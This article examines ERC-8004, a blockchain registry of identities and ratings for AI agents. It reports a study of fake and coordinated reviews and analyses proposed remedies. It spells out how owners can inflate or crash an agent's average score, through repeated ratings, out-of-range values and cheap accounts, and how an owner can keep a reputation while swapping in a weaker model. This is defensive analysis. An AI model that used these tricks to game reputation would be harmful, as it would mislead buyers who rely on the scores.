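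- The validation registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator might put down a deposit and run the job again. Alchemy, which sells blockchain software, reports that the designers withdrew this registry for rework, so it is not part of the official launch.

ERC-8004 does not handle payments, check owners' names or limit how many accounts a person can open, and it has no official score. In *ERC-8004*, an early draft of the standard, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) expected other services to turn the ratings into scores. They wanted protection to increase with the value at risk, with less for ordering a pizza and more for a medical diagnosis.

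In that draft, an agent had to authorise a customer before the customer could rate it. The launched version has no such rule. Contributors to the public *ERC-8004* discussion thread had argued that the rule would discourage feedback without stopping fake reviewers, since a dishonest owner could authorise a second account of their own.

### What people put in the registries

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

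| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once the flagged reviewers' are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

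Even 3 to 15 percent probably overstates the share of working agents, because a file can list a service that doesn't work. More than 49,000 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, shared one description of a trading agent. Some owners may have left registrations empty for innocent reasons, such as reserving a name for later.

Evidence is optional, so a rating without it can still come from a real customer. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of digital-dollar transfer used by x402, the agents' payment system. Only 6.2 percent had, and they wrote 5.1 percent of the ratings. The other reviewers may have paid in another way or used a free service. A monitoring company can also rate an agent without buying anything, by checking whether it is online, but that rating doesn't show whether the agent delivers what people pay for.

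These results don't show that buyers need sellers' legal names. The drug market AlphaBay had no verified names either, but it had an operator who held payments in escrow, settled disputes and banned sellers. ERC-8004 has no such operator, and few people have yet built anything that does these jobs.

### Why an average is easy to move

The reputation registry can calculate an average of an agent's ratings. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and its owner wants to raise the average to t by adding k ratings at the maximum value, M. The new average is (nm + kM)/(n + k). Setting this equal to t gives

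k = n(t − m)/(M − t).

If an agent has 10 ratings that average 80 out of 100, another 10 perfect ratings would raise its average to 90, and 30 would raise it to 95. One account can submit all of them, because the registry lets a reviewer rate the same agent repeatedly. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

Most agents have far fewer than 10 ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that, among ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed only one more perfect rating to reach 90. Submitting a rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base.

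In practice an attacker can do it with one rating, because the registry accepts numbers far above 100. In the example, a single rating of 190 raises the average from 80 to 90. An attacker can also lower an average with a large negative number. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting ratings to a fixed range and using the median, which one extreme value can't move far. But someone could still add many ordinary-looking ratings. If all 10 original ratings were 80, then 10 new ratings of 100 would raise both the median and the mean to 90. On Base, those 10 ratings would cost less than 3 cents in total.

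An average can also be meaningless even when nobody is cheating. Some reviewers on Ethereum used the label "review" for scores out of 5, and others used it for scores out of 100. An agent with one perfect score on each scale would average 52.5. On Base, more than 700 "ratings" above 100 were revenue figures.

### How reliable are the flags?

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced the first payment into each reviewer's account back to its original source and flagged reviewers who shared a source. A shared source is a reasonable clue because somebody who creates 100 accounts has to fund them all.

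The method can also flag people who have nothing to do with each other. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one account. The study excludes money that came from automated programs on the blockchain, but it doesn't mention exchanges' ordinary accounts or estimate how often the method flags independent reviewers.

On Base, only 770 ratings named a payment, and the method flagged 713 of them. At least 669 of the 770 referred to a payment that took place, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings did too. These reviewers may have been real customers whose accounts had a common source of money, owners buying from their own agents, or people who copied payment details from the public ledger, and the method can't distinguish between them.

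Some groups of reviewers do look coordinated from their behaviour. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73 percent of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts did nothing else afterwards. The operator sent the money through an automated program. The main method excludes funding of this kind, so it can miss fake reviewers as well as flag honest ones.

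Coordinated reviewers weren't always trying to raise scores. Among agents that still had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A company that uses several accounts to score agents automatically could produce such a pattern without intending to deceive anyone.

The exact share of fake reviewers is therefore uncertain. Even if every flag is wrong, it is still a problem that ratings are very cheap to buy and that few come with evidence of a transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, the 76 reviewers wrote an average of 387 ratings each, so buyers there were relying on a small number of opinions even if the reviewers were genuine.

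The study also doesn't show that false ratings led anyone to lose money. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received only 70 cents.

### The designers' reply

The designers warn in the standard that unfiltered summaries are vulnerable to fake accounts, and they never presented the raw average as a trustworthy score. Anyone who requests a summary from the registry must say which reviewers to include. The designers expect specialised services to choose reliable reviewers and calculate better scores. Xiong and colleagues include this defence in their paper, which they revised after hearing from the Ethereum team.

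This is a fair defence of the standard, but it doesn't help a buyer who needs a score now. Somebody still has to decide which reviewers are reliable, and Matos, in *Ethereum aims to stop rogue AI agents from stealing trust*, points out that whoever does this best could become a new gatekeeper. If the flags are right, even a perfect filter would leave 87 percent of the rated agents on Base with no ratings, because nobody has written honest ones for them.

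### When the agent behind a name changes

A human seller's record describes the person who would be harmed by losing it. With an AI agent, the quality of the work depends largely on the software, but the owner decides whether to protect the record.

An AI agent's owner can change its software and keep its record. Suppose a translation agent has done 970 of its 1,000 jobs well. Its owner then switches to a cheaper language model that does only 60 percent of jobs well. After 50 more jobs, the agent's overall success rate is still 95 percent, because the old model did most of the jobs. A lower score would hurt the owner, but the score falls slowly after the switch.

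The owner can also sell the token, and the ratings go with it. ERC-8004 clears the payment address when this happens, and setting a new one requires a signature from the new account. This prevents a thief from redirecting payments, but it doesn't prevent a dishonest person from buying a good record.

Copying creates the opposite problem, because an exact copy of a good agent starts with no ratings under its new name, even though the original's record would be a good guide to the copy's work. An agent on several blockchains also has a separate record on each. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* gives a first-hand example of one agent with three identities and three scores. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, so an owner could show customers the better score.

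One contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread argued that ratings are of little use for agents because the same agent can produce different results each time. For example, someone could buy a top-rated trading agent and lose money when the market falls. This is a good objection to relying on past trading profits, but variation alone doesn't make a record useless. If a bookseller ships 90 percent of orders, a buyer can't be sure that any one order will ship, but the rate is still useful to know.

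Another contributor objected that an agent's identity in *ERC-8004* doesn't include its language model. The reply was that buyers who care about the model should use validation to check it, and that others can rely on reputation. But the designers withdrew the validation registry. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying together the responsible user, the agent's code and its blockchain account, so that nobody can replace the code unnoticed.

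Tying an agent's record strictly to its code would penalise honest owners who improve their agents. If an owner updates the software every week and each version starts with no record, the agent will always be a newcomer. A registry could avoid this by keeping one record for the owner and another for each version. Buyers could then see that a reliable owner had just released an untested version.

### Making false ratings expensive

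Several remedies could make ERC-8004 scores more useful, but they protect against different things.

| Remedy | Does it limit fake accounts? | Does it reveal a new model? | Can a cheated buyer recover money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings backed by payments | It makes each fake rating cost more | No | No |
| Deposits | It makes each fake seller cost more | No | Yes, if someone can judge the work |
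| AgentValve | It limits what they can steal together at any one time | No | No |
| Domain names | Only if each domain counts once | Only if the owner changes the version number | Perhaps, if the domain leads to a company |
| Verified owners | Yes, if each owner counts once | No | Perhaps, through a court |

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or a confirmed task. A seller could still buy from himself and lose only the fees. If a marketplace took 5 percent of a $10 sale, each fake rating would cost about 50 cents. That is nearly 200 times the current cost on Base, but still cheap for someone hoping to steal $1,000. Giving more weight to larger payments would make cheating more expensive, but Matos warns that big spenders could then seem more credible than they are.

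The payments are also hard to check. Of the 669 payments on Base, 668 went to a shared escrow account, which later pays sellers at addresses that don't match the ones in the registry. A rule that counted only payments sent directly to a seller's registered address would reject almost all of them.

The developer of AgentBond, a deposit system described in the *ERC-8004* thread, proposes that agents lock up money before they accept work and lose it to the customer if they fail. AgentBond also scores agents on completed jobs and past disputes. The developer says nobody can fake this score because every part of it comes from a blockchain transaction, but an owner could hire their own agent 30 times from another account, and each transaction would be real. The deposit protects customers better than the score does, because a real customer can claim it.

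Somebody still has to decide whether the agent failed, and AgentBond leaves this to a majority vote of three reviewers. If a cheat controls 30 percent of the reviewer pool and the system picks three reviewers at random, the cheat will have a majority about 22 percent of the time. If the cheat controls 60 percent, this rises to 65 percent. Deposits therefore don't remove the need to stop people from opening many accounts.

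The designers left deposits out of ERC-8004 for a related reason. According to a reply in the *ERC-8004* thread, a deposit gives too little security without a way to verify work and settle disputes, and no single method would suit every kind of agent. Validators can rerun a calculation to check it, but they can't use that method to judge whether an agent wrote a good advertisement.

### Limiting what fake accounts can steal

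Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve accepts that people will open fake accounts, and tries to limit how much those accounts can take. It builds on the pipe model of trust, in which the cheat Max could lend the same trust to all of his fake accounts. AgentValve measures trust in money and prevents two payments from using the same trust at once:

1. The buyer's software finds one or more chains of trust that lead to the seller and have enough unused capacity for the payment.
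2. A program on the blockchain checks the chains, pays the seller and sets aside the same amount of trust on every link.
3. If the buyer reports good service, the program releases that trust and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, worth the amount of the payment. If the buyer reports bad service, the trust disappears. If the buyer says nothing before a deadline, the program releases the trust without adding a link.

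Suppose honest members' links to all of a cheat's accounts are worth $20 in total. The cheat can then take at most $20 at one time, whether they have one account or 10,000. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with up to 10,000 fake accounts, while losses grew with the number of accounts under the simpler rules they tested.

New sellers can get their first link from a few accounts that the system assumes are honest. A seller who wants $20 of trust has to pay a nonrefundable $20 fee, so stealing $20 straight away would bring no profit. This works like the entry fee in Friedman and Resnick's model.

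But a cheat can steal more than the $20 limit over time. If the cheat does one honest $20 job, the customer's good report adds another $20 of trust, and the cheat can then take $40. If buyers don't notice bad service before the deadline, the program releases the trust, and the cheat can use it to steal again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. They suggest that different services may need different deadlines, but a longer deadline also makes honest members wait longer to reuse their trust.

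Dishonest buyers can also do damage by giving bad reports to good sellers. To limit this, AgentValve caps the length of each chain and makes buyers earn trust by paying honest sellers. With a cap of six links, each dollar that a dishonest buyer pays to honest sellers can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest members.

Most agents don't have enough connections yet, and this is the biggest practical difficulty. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum payments and tried 100 sample purchases. The loosest limits they tested on the length and number of chains allowed only 50 purchases. For 44 of the others, there wasn't enough trust between buyer and seller under any limits. In larger and better-connected simulated networks, nearly all purchases could go through.

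Fees also make AgentValve impractical for very small payments. A payment between a buyer and seller with a direct link costs about 4 to 21 cents in fees, which is reasonable for a $50 purchase but not for a typical one-cent x402 payment.

### Tying an agent to a domain or an owner

Another approach ties agents to something harder to replace. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a system, still in draft, that links an agent to an internet domain name. The agent proves with a certificate that it controls the name, and a public log records its registration. If a well-known bank runs an agent under its own domain, a customer can check that the agent belongs to the bank and judge it by what they already know about the bank.

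For an unknown seller, a domain name is mainly a pseudonym that costs money. A new domain might cost $10 a year, thousands of times as much as a rating on Base. But an owner can create any number of agents under one domain, so a registry would benefit from that cost only if it counted them together. Agent Name Service says that applications using its system must "still decide what a peer may do". Its example of an agent's address includes a version number, which could help buyers notice a new model if the owner updates the number.

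A stronger approach is to tie each agent to a responsible person. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues that every agent should have a verifiable identity, clear limits on what it can do, and a link to a person who can withdraw its authority at any time. Without these safeguards, he says, merchants and banks can't reliably tell a legitimate purchase from one made by a hijacked agent.

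This would help most when a seller or bank needs to know whether a buyer's agent has permission to spend. A draft standard called ERC-8226, which its developers describe in the *ERC-8004* thread, would record who authorised an agent, how much it can spend and when the permission ends. A payment program could then block any purchase outside those limits. However, the record wouldn't show whether the seller will deliver something worth the price.

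The link must also lead to someone who can be identified. Another proposal in the thread would attach the authorising party's signature to each of an agent's transactions. The signature identifies a blockchain account, but the account's owner may be just as anonymous as the agent.

A registry doesn't need people's names just to stop fake reviewers. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each person or organisation instead of each account. A personhood credential could do this by giving all of one person's agents a single shared vote. Grouping accounts by their source of money is easier to introduce, but it could leave all of an exchange's customers sharing one vote.

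Many of the people who recommend these systems would benefit from their adoption. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, and the projects he praises come from companies such as Google and Mastercard. The people promoting AgentBond and ERC-8226 in the discussion thread also develop them. The proposals may still be right, but claims that agents can't trade without such systems deserve some scepticism. Zhang and colleagues cite a figure of more than 160 million payments in the year before June 2026 through x402, which doesn't require a verified owner. Most were tiny, so Shikiar may still be right about large payments. His article gives no evidence on whether agents with verified owners cheat less.
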